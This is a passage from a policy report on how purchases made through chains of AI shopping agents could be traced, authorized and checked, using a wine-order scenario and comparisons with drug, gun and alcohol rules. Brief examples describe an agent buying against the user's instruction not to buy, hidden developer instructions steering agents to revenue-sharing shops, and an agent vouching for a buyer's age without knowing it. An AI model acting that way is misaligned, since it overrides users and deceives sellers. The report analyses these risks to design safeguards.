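Under Visa's protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop can check the signature against a key that Visa recognises. Mastercard ties its tokens to registered agents. The card provides a second way to trace the purchase to Ana, because the issuing bank knows whose card it is.

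But the shop learns nothing about A or B from the network's approval of C. If A signs the order because only A has approval, the shop may never find out that B and C took part.

| Design | Who vouches | Where the trace leads | What the shop learns about earlier agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | OpenID provider | Ana | Nothing, unless C also presents the chained grants |
| GLEIF's proposal | An approved issuer for the company, the company for its officer, the officer for the agent | The organisation that deployed the agent | Undecided for sub-agents |
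| Card network recognition | Visa or Mastercard | The approved agent's provider, and Ana through her bank | Nothing by default |
| Chained mandates | Ana's wallet or A's provider at the start, then each agent for the next | The signer of the first mandate | The key behind each grant, but no company name unless someone has registered the key |

The methods could work together. Chained mandates could show how authority reached C, company credentials could link the keys to named companies, and the card network could handle the payment. But the companies would first need a common standard for verifying a chain with several hand-overs.

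Proposals also differ on whether an agent needs its own identity. GLEIF argues that companies could start without a universal identity for agents, because an agent's model, tools and instructions keep changing. It may be enough to know who authorized an action and what the authorization allowed. The internet draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats agents as separate actors with their own identifiers. For Ana's complaint, an identifier for C would help investigators find the right log, but they would still need a company to answer for its contents.

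### What each hand-over should record

In the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The purchase may have gone through because the user had approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier.

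Records can also be hard to match. A retailer may recognise the agent's provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use a different label for the same customer. Luitel had a similar problem when tracking organisations over time in data-breach records, because an organisation's history split whenever its identifier changed.

GLEIF wants a record of what each party verified, by whom and under what conditions, but leaves its contents to future work. In the meantime, a reasonable minimum for B's hand-over to C would include:

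- a reference number for Ana's task and a hash of the grant B received from A
- both agents' public keys, the companies responsible for them, and who vouched for each link
- B's full instruction to C, with the limits on amount, shops and goods
- when B made the grant, when C accepted it and when it expires
- what each side checked, the result, and how recent its information about withdrawals was
- the version of each agent's model and standing instructions
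- the outcome, either an order with its receipts or a further grant

When C accepts the task, both agents should sign the log entries for the hand-over, and C should later add the outcome and sign that too. Each provider should keep a copy. C's provider then can't invent an instruction, because it would need B's signature, or deny that C accepted one, because C signed for it. Each provider could also send a hash of its log to an outside service every day so that later changes can be detected.

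The standing instructions matter because tracing a purchase to the right company may not explain why it was made. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a developer can give a shopping agent instructions, hidden from the user, to favour shops that share revenue. Christina Lee, a law professor, calls such developers "shadow principals". If the wine club had told C to prefer a certain shop, Ana would need a record of that instruction to understand why C bought there. But the record would show only what the provider claimed was running. GLEIF considers it an open problem to prove that an agent ran in its authorized configuration.

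### Reconstructing the wine order

Suppose A told B that Ana wanted red wine for steak, and C ordered $110 of Sauternes on Friday at 17:00. Assume that the shop and Ana's wallet company accept AP2 mandates chained from A to B to C, although version 0.2 of the protocol doesn't yet define how to chain them. When Ana complains on Sunday, an investigator could proceed like this:

1. Find the charge in the wallet company's records, with the closed payment mandate and the payment receipt. The mandate contains a hash that identifies the shop's order.
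2. Use the hash to request the signed order, the closed checkout mandate and the checkout receipt from the shop.
3. Calculate the order's hash again, test both mandates against Ana's conditions, and check that each receipt refers to the right mandate.
4. Follow the signatures from C's closed mandates back through B's and A's grants to Ana's open mandates.
5. Ask the registrars which companies controlled the agents' keys on Friday.
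6. Obtain the agents' messages from the three providers and compare the instructions at each hand-over.

The third step largely follows the dispute checks in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*. The specification doesn't say how long anyone must keep these documents or how an investigator should obtain them. It notes that an automated way to request the checkout mandate, using the payment mandate's transaction number as the key, would be very useful, but leaves this for a later version.

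| Evidence | Who should have it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's original request | A's provider | That she wanted wine for steak |
| Ana's open mandates | A's and C's providers; the shop and wallet company have the parts they needed | The limits she approved |
| A's grant to B and B's grant to C | The agents' providers; the shop and wallet company have copies | How authority reached C |
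| Signed order, closed checkout mandate and checkout receipt | C's provider and the shop | What C ordered and whether the shop accepted the mandate |
| Closed payment mandate and payment receipt | C's provider, the wallet company, the processor and sometimes the card network | What C was allowed to pay and whether the payment was accepted |
| A's message to B | A's and B's providers | Whether A passed on the request for red wine |
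| B's message to C | B's and C's providers | Whether B changed the request |
| B's internal log | B's provider only | Why B chose C and whether it checked the order |
| Links between keys and companies | The registrars | Which companies ran the agents |

The mandates and receipts can show that C had permission to spend the money and that the shop sold what C ordered. The investigator needs the messages to find out where "red wine for steak" was dropped. Under AP2, the receipts go to the shopping agent and the payment companies, so B, A and Ana might never see them unless C passes them up the chain.

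#### If B's records are gone

Even if B's provider kept no records, or closed on Saturday and wiped its servers, the investigator can still prove that A authorized B to spend up to $350 and that B authorized C to spend up to $120, because C had to present both grants to make the purchase.

The instructions are harder to verify. A's provider has A's message asking B for red wine. C's provider may produce a message from B asking for "something sweet and impressive". If B signed that message, the investigator can check the signature and conclude that B changed the request. If B didn't sign it, C's provider could have written it on Sunday to protect itself, and B's provider can no longer contradict it.

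It would probably be impossible to prove whether C told B that the shop had only Sauternes left and B approved it without asking Ana, whether B checked C's order at all, or whether B chose C because C's provider paid B a commission. If Ana had cancelled the wine on Friday afternoon, A's log could show that A sent B the cancellation, but not that B received it.

Even B's signatures may become less useful. To use them, the investigator needs B's public key and the registrar's statement linking it to the company, so the registrar has to keep old entries after a company closes. Someone might also obtain B's abandoned private key and sign a grant with a false date. A reliable date on the shop's receipt offers some protection, because the receipt refers to C's closed mandate, which is linked by hashes to B's grant. B's grant must therefore have existed when the shop signed the receipt.

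The loss is worse if A signs every purchase itself, as it would have to under the current version of AP2. The shop's and wallet company's documents then show only A. B and C appear only in private logs, and A's provider may know only about B. If B's provider closes, there may be nothing left to connect C with the wine, and C's provider could deny any involvement. A central server that records earlier agents in its tokens would preserve their names, but not what they told each other.

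B's provider could reduce this risk by sending A's provider a signed copy of each hand-over record. If B's provider objects that this would reveal its suppliers, the companies could instead leave an encrypted copy with an outside service, which would release it only during a dispute or if B's provider closed.

### How much the shop should know about Ana

The shop has good reasons to want Ana's name. If the payment fails after the courier has taken the wine, the shop can pursue her directly instead of relying on three software companies, any of which might ignore it or have closed. If the trace ended at a company instead of a verified person, that company might be an empty shell whose owners could dissolve it and set up another the next week. One person can also run thousands of agents under different keys, so a shop that limits a rare wine to one bottle per customer needs some way to tell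 how many people are ordering.

There are also strong reasons not to give every merchant the buyer's name. Most purchases never lead to a dispute, and the shop doesn't ask for identification from someone who pays cash for a bottle. An agent may also contact 50 shops where Ana would have visited three. If it named her each time, 50 companies would have a record of what she wanted, including 49 that sold her nothing. Any of them could leak the record or use it to charge her more. That might only be annoying for wine, but it could be dangerous for someone buying a pregnancy test or a book about leaving a violent partner.

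AP2's selective disclosure already hides from the shop the parts of a mandate it doesn't need. GLEIF also describes proofs that show a spending limit is high enough without revealing it. C could prove that Ana's $600 limit covers a $110 order without telling the shop how much she was willing to spend. GLEIF sees no necessary conflict between verifying a transaction and keeping it confidential.

This doesn't help a shop that later has a good reason to find Ana. Her wallet company could give the shop a pseudonym, such as "customer 58213", and keep a record linking it to her name. Each shop would get a different number, so shops couldn't combine their records. The wallet company would reveal her name only under conditions fixed in advance, such as a court order or a recall of contaminated wine. To help a shop enforce a limit of one bottle per customer, the company could give all of Ana's agents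 the same number at that shop.

GLEIF describes a planned feature of this kind in zERC20, a system for private digital-currency transfers whose developer contributed to the paper. After a valid legal request, the operator could give an investigator a key that reveals one account's transactions. The account holder wouldn't have to consent, and other people's transactions would stay hidden.

Pseudonyms depend heavily on the company that holds the names. A thief could steal the list, a government could demand more names than the conditions allow, or the company could close and leave nobody able to match the pseudonyms to names. The company could split the information between two organisations so that neither could identify Ana alone, but the shop would then need both organisations to survive and cooperate. A pseudonym also does little to hide Ana's identity if C sends her email or home address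 with the order.

For an ordinary bottle of wine, the best balance seems to be telling the shop which company answers for the order and revealing Ana's name only on stated grounds. That depends on the company being real, reachable and willing to respond. If it isn't, the shop has a much stronger case for asking who she is. Some purchases, such as airline tickets, need a name from the start.

The records need similar limits. GLEIF warns against turning the evidence for disputes into "a surveillance artifact". Ana's messages about her dinner might mention a guest's illness or who is no longer invited. Her providers may need to keep those messages for a while, but the shop could keep only a hash of them, which would let it confirm later that nobody had changed the originals.

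### Official work in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage of its work on agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists mostly of questions. The centre asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how organisations should issue, update and withdraw agents' keys.

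The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has released a summary of the comments and plans a project to demonstrate possible solutions. According to the NCCoE project page, it will continue to publish material and review feedback. NIST has also started a series of blog posts. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, August 2026) explains why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026) covers design principles. The wine shop does not yet have a finished standard to use.

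The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, would give NIST the more specific task of identifying or developing standards for verifying agents, for granting and withdrawing their authority, and for keeping records of what they do. The bill would also require large online platforms to give users' agents access. The agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove providers that broke the rules. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, where it was pending when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it.

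An earlier version, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, addresses chains directly. It would let A hand authority to another company's agent only with Ana's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and B would owe her the same duties that A does. Ana would therefore know about B before it spent anything. It isn't clear whether she could approve "any caterer A chooses" or would have to approve B by name.

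The draft would also require agents to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, except for records the user has told the agent to delete. The exception protects Ana's privacy but can make a purchase harder to trace. If she had changed her mind and asked for a sweet wine, she could delete that message and then complain about the Sauternes. A narrower exception could let her delete personal details but not the signed grants and hashes.

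Even if Congress passed the bill, it might not cover Ana's order. The June draft applies to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month, which excludes a neighbourhood wine shop. Luitel also notes that the bill as introduced doesn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the final purchase across different companies' systems. Even if each provider kept excellent records of its own part, an investigator could still be unable to connect them.

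IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that a separate House bill, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks. Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed it after the Hugging Face breach.

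In February 2026, a consortium that includes Google Payments and Visa Europe proposed extending the EU's planned business wallet to AI agents. GLEIF reports that the proposal doesn't yet specify how agent credentials would work. The wallet could eventually help a shop confirm which company is behind an agent, but a private customer like Ana would need a separate credential.

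## Handing restricted goods to someone acting for the buyer

Tracing begins after the wine has left the shop. For some goods, including wine, the law also controls the earlier handover, when a shop worker has to decide whether to give them to someone buying or collecting for another person. A courier collects the bottles that C ordered, and whoever takes them at Ana's door has to be old enough to drink them.

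Pharmacies, gun dealers and liquor stores have worked under such rules for decades. They make a useful comparison for AI agents because people have tried hard to get around them, and researchers and auditors have recorded some of the results. US law treats the main cases quite differently:

| Situation | Who may act for someone else | What to check before release | What goes on record | Can the helper pass the job on? | Who answers for an error |
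|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a doctor's prescription for a controlled drug | An agent the doctor has appointed | Whether the prescription is valid | The prescription, and ideally a written agreement | No, under the DEA's sample agreement | Doctor and pharmacist |
| Collecting a patient's medicine | A relative or friend, at the pharmacist's discretion | Whether the person seems to be acting for the patient; in some states, ID for some drugs | Depends on the state | Federal privacy rules don't address this | Mainly the pharmacy |
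| Ordering the most restricted drugs for a business | A person with a power of attorney | The signature and the signer's authority | The order and the power of attorney | No; the business has to grant a new power | The business and its supplier |
| Buying pseudoephedrine at a counter | Nobody; whoever collects it counts as the buyer | Photo ID and the amount | A signed logbook entry | No | The seller, and a buyer who lies |
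| Buying a gun from a dealer | Nobody, apart from genuine gifts | ID, a signed form and a background check | The form | No | A buyer who lies, and a dealer who breaks the rules |
| Receiving alcohol at home | A courier, where the state allows it | The recipient's age | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state: the shop, the courier or the delivery company |

### Carrying a prescription

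Federal law sorts drugs with a potential for abuse, such as opioids, into five schedules. Doctors can prescribe those in Schedules II to V, and Schedule II has the tightest rules. A nurse or secretary often deals with the pharmacy for the doctor. *Role of Authorized Agents in Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacies* (2010), a policy statement from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which regulates these drugs, describes the limits on that help.

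The policy lets an agent communicate a doctor's prescription but not decide what to prescribe. The doctor has to decide that the patient needs the drug, specify the details, such as the strength and quantity, and sign. The agent may write out the prescription for the doctor to sign. For a drug in Schedules III to V, the agent may also phone the pharmacy with the details the doctor has supplied, as long as they are complete. Schedule II drugs normally need a written or electronic prescription. In an emergency the doctor can order a Schedule II drug by phone, but has to make the call personally.

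C has much more freedom than a doctor's agent, because C chooses the bottle and the shop. A doctor has no power to let a nurse choose the drug. C's role would be closest to that of a doctor's agent if Ana signed a closed mandate herself and C only had to deliver it.

The DEA recommends that doctors appoint their agents in writing and provides a sample agreement. The sample names both people, lists three permitted tasks and forbids the agent to delegate them, so under the narrowing rule the agent has no hand-overs left. The agreement ends if the doctor's registration lapses, the agent leaves the job or either of them revokes it. The doctor can give copies to pharmacies that regularly hear from the agent, and should tell those pharmacies when the agreement ends. This is manageable for a practice that deals with a few pharmacies, but Ana couldn't do it because she doesn't know which shops C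 has approached.

The pharmacist's own duty is probably the most useful part for AI agents. The doctor is responsible for prescribing properly, but the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility" and can be liable for filling an invalid one. A pharmacist who has a copy of the agency agreement still has this duty, and may have to ask more questions if something looks odd, perhaps by calling the doctor. By contrast, a wine shop that has run all of AP2's checks in code has done what the protocol requires, even if the order looks strange.

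The rules for collecting a medicine are looser. Federal privacy regulations (45 CFR 164.510) let pharmacists use their professional judgment in handing a filled prescription to someone acting for the patient, even if the patient hasn't named that person in advance. A pharmacist can treat a request for a particular patient's medicine as evidence that the person is involved in the patient's care. Some states require anyone collecting a controlled drug to show ID.

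Knowing about the prescription therefore works a little like a token that anyone can use, and a neighbour who heard about it might be able to collect the medicine too. Pharmacies accept that risk because otherwise sick people would have to collect their own antibiotics.

### Ordering drugs for a business

A pharmacy must use an official order form, DEA Form 222, or a digitally signed electronic order to order Schedule II drugs from a wholesaler. The same rules cover Schedule I drugs such as heroin, which have no accepted medical use in the US and go mainly to researchers.

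The pharmacy can let other people sign these orders by giving each of them a power of attorney, a document that authorizes one person to act for another. The regulation, 21 CFR 1305.05 (reproduced by FindLaw), requires the signatures of the person granting the power, the person receiving it and two witnesses. The pharmacy must keep the document with the order records for inspection and can revoke it at any time.

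Only the owner, a partner or a company officer can grant the power of attorney, depending on how the business is organised. Older wording also let whoever signed the latest DEA registration application grant or revoke powers. Some of that wording survived a 2019 reform, but the DEA removed the rest in March 2026, according to *DEA Fine Tunes Power of Attorney and DEA-222 Requirements* (Houck, 2026). A pharmacy manager who has a power of attorney but isn't an officer therefore can't appoint an assistant to sign orders. An officer has to grant the assistant a new power, so authority is never delegated more than once. If Ana's dinner worked this way, she would have to appoint B and C herself.

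During the 2019 reform, Costco and Kroger Health asked the DEA to drop the witness requirement for powers of attorney signed electronically. The agency accepted electronic signatures but kept the requirement. In *New Single-Sheet Format for U.S. Official Order Form* (2019), the DEA argued that having two more people confirm the document makes a fraudulent power of attorney much less likely, and that an electronic signature is not an adequate substitute.

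These powers last until someone revokes them, so it is worth being careful when granting them. Requiring two witnesses might make sense when a company gives an AI agent open-ended authority over its purchasing, but it would be excessive for a $120 wine order that expires on Friday.

The DEA requires each person who signs electronic orders to have a digital certificate, which links that person to a public key. Under eCFR's *Requirements for storing and using a private key for digitally signing orders*, only the certificate holder may use the matching private key, which rules out sharing it. The holder must not make backup copies of the key and must report a theft within 24 hours of confirming it.

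The supplier also has duties under eCFR's *Requirements for recipients of digitally signed orders*. Before filling an order, the supplier must verify the signature and check that the certificate had not expired when the holder signed, has not been revoked, and covers the drugs in the order.

These resemble the checks the wine shop would make on C's mandates, and they would bar A from lending C its private key. But the drug rules also assume that each key has one human holder who can guard it and be punished for misusing it, and no person is present when C signs.

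### The real buyer of a gun

Anyone who buys a gun from a licensed US dealer must fill in Form 4473 and state whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer". Bruce Abramski answered yes when buying a handgun for his uncle. His uncle could legally own a gun, so Abramski argued that the answer didn't affect whether the sale was lawful. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *Abramski v. United States* (2014).

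The dealer has to identify the buyer and run a background check on that person. If the dealer checks the nephew, it learns nothing about the uncle. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these duties apply even if the real buyer is eligible. The dealer couldn't lawfully have sold the gun if it had known Abramski was buying for someone else, so his false answer was material to the sale. It was also a false statement about information the dealer has to keep on file.

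Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had not made it a crime for one eligible person to buy a gun for another. That is a serious objection to the majority's reading of the statute. As a matter of design, though, the majority's position is easy to defend, because a dealer can't check whether the real buyer is eligible without knowing who he is.

The form allows genuine gifts. Someone who buys a gun to give to an eligible relative counts as the actual buyer if they use their own money, but not if they use the relative's. In 2022, Congress created a separate crime, 18 U.S.C. § 932, for buying a gun for someone the buyer knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, can't legally have one. The maximum sentence is usually 15 years.

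An AI agent could still compare guns, pay an online seller and have the chosen gun shipped to a local dealer. But the user would then have to go to the dealer, show ID, sign the form and pass the background check. The check applies to the person who will own the gun, however many agents took part earlier.

This suggests that if a rule for other restricted goods depends on who ends up with them, the seller needs to know about that person, and a list of every agent in the chain is no substitute. For most of Ana's shopping, the seller doesn't need to know about her, but for wine it needs to know only her age.

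### Counting cold tablets across pharmacies

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines, is also a key ingredient of home-made methamphetamine. Congress restricted its sale in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, which became law in March 2006. DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) put into effect the act's daily and 30-day limits and its requirement to record most sales.

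A shop may sell one buyer no more than 3.6 grams a day, however many transactions the buyer makes. A buyer may purchase no more than 9 grams in 30 days across all shops. Mail-order and mobile sellers may sell one buyer no more than 7.5 grams in 30 days.

eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* contains the current rules for sellers. The shop must keep the product behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and the buyer must show photo ID and sign a logbook. The logbook lists the product, the quantity, the buyer's name and address, and the time of the sale. The only exception is for a single package with no more than 60 milligrams. The shop must keep each entry for at least two years and train the staff who deal with buyers. A buyer who knowingly makes a false entry risks up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

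The seller also has to hand the product directly to the purchaser. If a man buys cold tablets for his sick wife, the logbook shows his name, and the tablets presumably count against his limit. The shop doesn't have to find out who will take them. This makes the check quick but leaves a large gap, because the purchaser could be buying the tablets for anyone.

Mail-order sellers, by contrast, may ship to a third person, but only if they verify the identities of both the buyer and the recipient and confirm that both live at the addresses they gave. Of these rules, this one is closest to Ana's situation, in which one party places the order and another receives the goods.

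#### What the tracking stopped

A paper logbook shows only one shop's sales, so a buyer could reach the daily limit at one pharmacy and then buy more at another. By December 2012, 19 states had electronic systems that checked each sale against a shared database and sent the shop an alert to refuse any sale that would break a limit. Seventeen of those states used the same system, the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which also linked their records. Ana's wallet company could run a similar shared counter for her budget.

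The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined these systems in a study finished in January 2013. NPLEx did what its designers intended. In 2011, it recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked 435,406 others, or about 2.7% of all attempts. Most blocked buyers had reached their purchase limit, though some were under age or had been convicted of making methamphetamine.

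It didn't stop people from making the drug. The number of methamphetamine labs and related sites that police reported had fallen from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, after the first sales restrictions. By 2010 it had risen above 15,000. The three states with the longest experience of electronic tracking saw large increases:

| State | Tracking began | Lab incidents in 2007 | Lab incidents in 2011 |
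|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |

Part of the explanation is a new production method that used less pseudoephedrine and needed no equipment beyond a plastic bottle. The other part is smurfing, in which a group of people each buy the legal maximum and pool their purchases. The organisers' recruits included students, elderly people and homeless people. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, which left plenty of money to pay the recruits.

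Some groups also used false IDs. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams in nine months. That is roughly 9 grams per ID, the federal limit for one person over 30 days. NPLEx blocked only one of their purchases, for 2.4 grams. Eight people using their real names could have bought almost as much within the federal limit, 648 grams over the same period.

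These figures show that a limit on each person fails to limit a group if recruiting another person is easy. They don't show that tracking was useless. GAO had no comparison group for the three states in the table, and the labs might have spread even faster without tracking.

Blocking sales also unexpectedly hindered investigations. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that recorded excessive purchases without stopping them, and police could use those records to get a search warrant. After the switch to NPLEx, buyers could no longer exceed the limit, so suspects were harder to identify. False IDs made the database less reliable, and prosecutors increasingly wanted eyewitness evidence before bringing charges.

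#### A comparison with Western Australia

Western Australia gives pharmacists more discretion. Its system, ProjectSTOP, shows the pharmacist a customer's recent purchases and refusals, and the pharmacist decides whether to sell. Pharmacies could join from 2007, and the state made the system mandatory in November 2010.

Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues analysed 2,573,905 requests for pseudoephedrine made at 572 pharmacies between December 2007 and February 2014 (*Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, 2016). Pharmacists refused 0.9% of them and recorded another 2.2% as "safety sales", which staff may make when they fear for their safety. NPLEx lets shops override a block for the same reason.

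Before the system became mandatory, refusals per pharmacy, adjusted for population, were rising by about 14% a year. Afterwards they levelled off for six to eight months, then fell by about 20% a year. Hattingh and colleagues suggest that the plateau may have occurred because buyers were being refused at pharmacies that had not previously used the system. Total requests did not change suddenly, but they fell by about 7% a year after November 2010.

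The authors see this as a success, and it may well be, but refusals could have fallen either because buyers gave up or because they learned to stay below the threshold. The study had no comparison region, and it counted requests, not drug production. Its clearest lesson for a shared counter is that buyers can easily get around it by going to sellers outside the system.

### The age check at the door

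States write most of the US rules on alcohol delivery. They differ on whether outside couriers may deliver, what a courier has to record, and whom to punish when wine reaches someone under 21. The basic difficulty everywhere is that the shop makes the sale but has to rely on a courier it may never see again to check the recipient's age.

The best-known test of online alcohol sales is by Rebecca Williams and Kurt Ribisl of the University of North Carolina. Alcohol Reports' *Internet Alcohol Sales to Minors* (2012) reproduces their abstract. In July 2011, eight people aged 18 to 20 ordered alcohol from 100 popular online sellers, and 45 of the orders arrived. Age checks stopped 28 orders, so the other 27 failed for other reasons.

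A later study at the same university looked at eBay. According to UNC Center for Health Promotion and Disease Prevention's *Minors able to buy alcohol on eBay, new study finds* (2013), the seller in both of the study's wine orders asked FedEx to verify the recipient's age. FedEx did not, and both buyers got their wine without proving their age. Two deliveries are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how a seller can request the right check and not know that nobody made it.

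More recent research suggests that the problem persists, though little of it measures the same thing. Medical Xpress (2020) reports a study of online alcohol retailers in Australia, 75.4% of which advertised that they would leave alcohol unattended at an address. 69% of retailers were willing to do this even if they had never verified the buyer's age. The study looked at what retailers offered and did not track what happened to orders. The researcher, Ms Colbert, argues that age checks on delivery should be mandatory because the doorstep is the only place where anyone sees the buyer.

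*Availability of Alcohol on an Online Third-Party Delivery Platform Across London Boroughs* found many outlets on the delivery app Deliveroo offering rapid delivery of alcohol, often by drivers who had no legal responsibility for checking age. *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a literature review, covers six studies that considered age checks on purchase or delivery. Compliance varied substantially by place and method of measurement, so it would be a mistake to apply Williams and Ribisl's 45% to a delivery app in 2026.

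Checks in person also fail often. In Lithuania, where the minimum age is 20, shops must ask alcohol buyers under 25 for ID. In 2022, researchers sent young adults to try to buy alcohol in 239 shops, using testers of legal age to avoid illegal sales. *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age* reports that staff were willing to sell in 107 of the shops, or 44.8%. Staff were more likely to sell without asking for ID at weekends, or when the tester was the only customer in the queue. If staff are less careful when there are no onlookers, couriers may be too, since other people are rarely present at a doorstep delivery.

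The history of online cigarette sales is more encouraging. In a 2003 study, as many as 92% of online sellers sold to underage buyers, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Online retailers, shipping companies give minors access to alcohol, study finds*. State and federal laws later required age checks and restricted payment and delivery. Williams, who also worked on this research, said these changes had made it harder for sellers to reach minors. A few payment and delivery companies are easier to supervise than thousands of websites, and AI agents mostly depend on the same kinds of companies.

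### Applying the rules to Ana's wine

DEA, GAO and the alcohol researchers were writing about people, so applying their work to AI agents is a matter of inference. For Ana's wine, a reasonable procedure might be:

1. Ana's wallet company confirms that she is over 21 and adds a signed proof to her mandate. The proof doesn't need to include her date of birth.
2. C orders the wine. The shop checks the chain of grants and the proof of age, and records who may receive the delivery.
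3. The courier collects the bottles with a single-use code for this order. The shop records the courier's name and the delivery company.
4. At the door, the courier checks the recipient's photo ID. If no permitted adult is there, the wine goes back to the shop.
5. The courier's device signs a record of the check, with the time and the result but no copy of the ID. The shop keeps it with the order and sends a copy back through C and B to A.

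The first step can't replace the fourth, because even a perfect proof of Ana's age doesn't help if her 17-year-old nephew opens the door. The fifth step addresses the failure in the eBay study, because the shop would at least notice if the record of the check was missing. A careless courier could still press "yes" without looking, so the shop or the regulator would have to send out test buyers from time to time.

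#### What carries over

A check on release works for AI agents because it doesn't depend on the whole chain being honest. Even if B had lied to C about who wanted the wine, the courier could still refuse to give it to a teenager.

The requirement for a named authorizer can also apply to AI agents. Under the strict version in the drug-ordering rules, the business must directly authorize everyone who signs. Ana could do the same by barring A from delegating the purchase when she signs a mandate for restricted goods. A could still ask C to find a wine, but A would have to place the order. This seems excessive for a dinner but about right for a hospital's opioids.

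Shops could also combine their counts of restricted purchases. To enforce a winery's limit of one rare bottle per customer, Ana's wallet company would have to give all the winery's retailers the same pseudonym for her, which would also let them combine their records of what she bought. The pseudoephedrine rules sensibly limit how such records are used. Sellers may give logbook data to law enforcement, but nobody may use it except to enforce the law or recall a product. Without a similar restriction, insurers and advertisers would be eager to get records of who buys how much wine.

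The police complaints about NPLEx suggest that shops should also keep records of the orders they refuse. AP2's signed rejections would provide these records. One refusal means little, but forty refused orders for the same address might show that someone's agent is testing which shops forget to ask for an age check.

The hardest rule to copy is the pharmacist's duty to look beyond valid paperwork. In principle, a wine shop could accept a similar duty and hold orders for a person to review when, say, six supposedly separate customers want the same wine delivered to one flat. But pharmacists are professionally trained and can lose their licences. A shop that filled thousands of agents' orders a day would probably leave the review to another program, which would need clear rules on what counts as suspicious. The shop would also have a reason to set the threshold high, because it might lose a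 sale each time it stopped an order.

#### What doesn't carry over

Most of these checks require someone to be physically present. The pharmacist compares a face with a photo, and the gun buyer has to appear in person. C has no body, so nobody can check it this way. For restricted goods, at least one step probably still has to happen in person, and in Ana's case the obvious place is the doorstep.

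The old rules also rely on evasion taking time. A teenager who wants wine has to fill in a new order for each website, and a smurf has to travel to each pharmacy. An agent can try many shops at almost no cost. Suppose that each shop would deliver to a minor 45% of the time, as in the 2011 test, and that the results are independent. The chance that at least one order arrives is then:

```text
1 shop:   1 - 0.55    = 45%
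3 shops:  1 - 0.55^3  = 83%
5 shops:  1 - 0.55^5  = 95%
```

The 45% figure is old, and results from real shops wouldn't be fully independent, since several might use the same courier. Still, a check that stops half of all attempts is close to useless against software that keeps trying, though it might be tolerable when people try only once or twice.

Criminal penalties are the other safeguard missing here, because C can't go to prison. The warning beside the pseudoephedrine logbook is meant to deter the person signing it from lying, and Abramski was convicted of a federal crime for one false answer. If C told the wine shop that the buyer was 21 without knowing the buyer's age, a prosecutor would need to find a person or company behind the statement, and might also have to prove that they knew it was false. C's provider could truthfully say it had never heard of the order.

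Lawmakers could deal with this by putting the duty on the provider instead and fining it for each false statement about age, even if no one at the company knew about it. That would give the provider a reason to make C pass on a signed proof of age and never vouch for the buyer's age on its own. The shop would be wise to require signed proof too, because a buyer's agent trying to complete its task has a strong incentive to say the buyer is old enough.

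## Deciding whether the user is bound by the purchase

Suppose the courier hands over the Sauternes, and Ana reads the label and refuses to pay. The shop can produce C's signed order and an unbroken chain of grants, but it also needs a legal rule that binds Ana to C's order. In US law, that rule could come from agency law, which covers people who act for other people, or from newer statutes on electronic commerce, which cover contracts that programs make. The people who wrote these rules didn't have a chain like Ana's in mind.

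### Why C is not an agent in law

Courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a non-binding summary of US agency law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. The institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) define agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal shows that the agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty.

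C doesn't fit this definition. It isn't a person, it can't legally consent, and it has no money to compensate Ana if it serves someone else's interests. An official comment to the Restatement treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". So if a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other faulty tool.

Ana therefore can't avoid paying just because C is software. The comment might even weaken her position, because a principal can sometimes disown the acts of an agent who exceeds instructions, but that defense isn't available to someone using a tool such as a fax machine.

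The word "use" in the comment is hard to apply to C. Ana plainly uses A, but she has never heard of C. B set C to work, and C's provider runs it on its own computers. Ana, B, or C's provider could count as C's user.

### How two programs can make a contract

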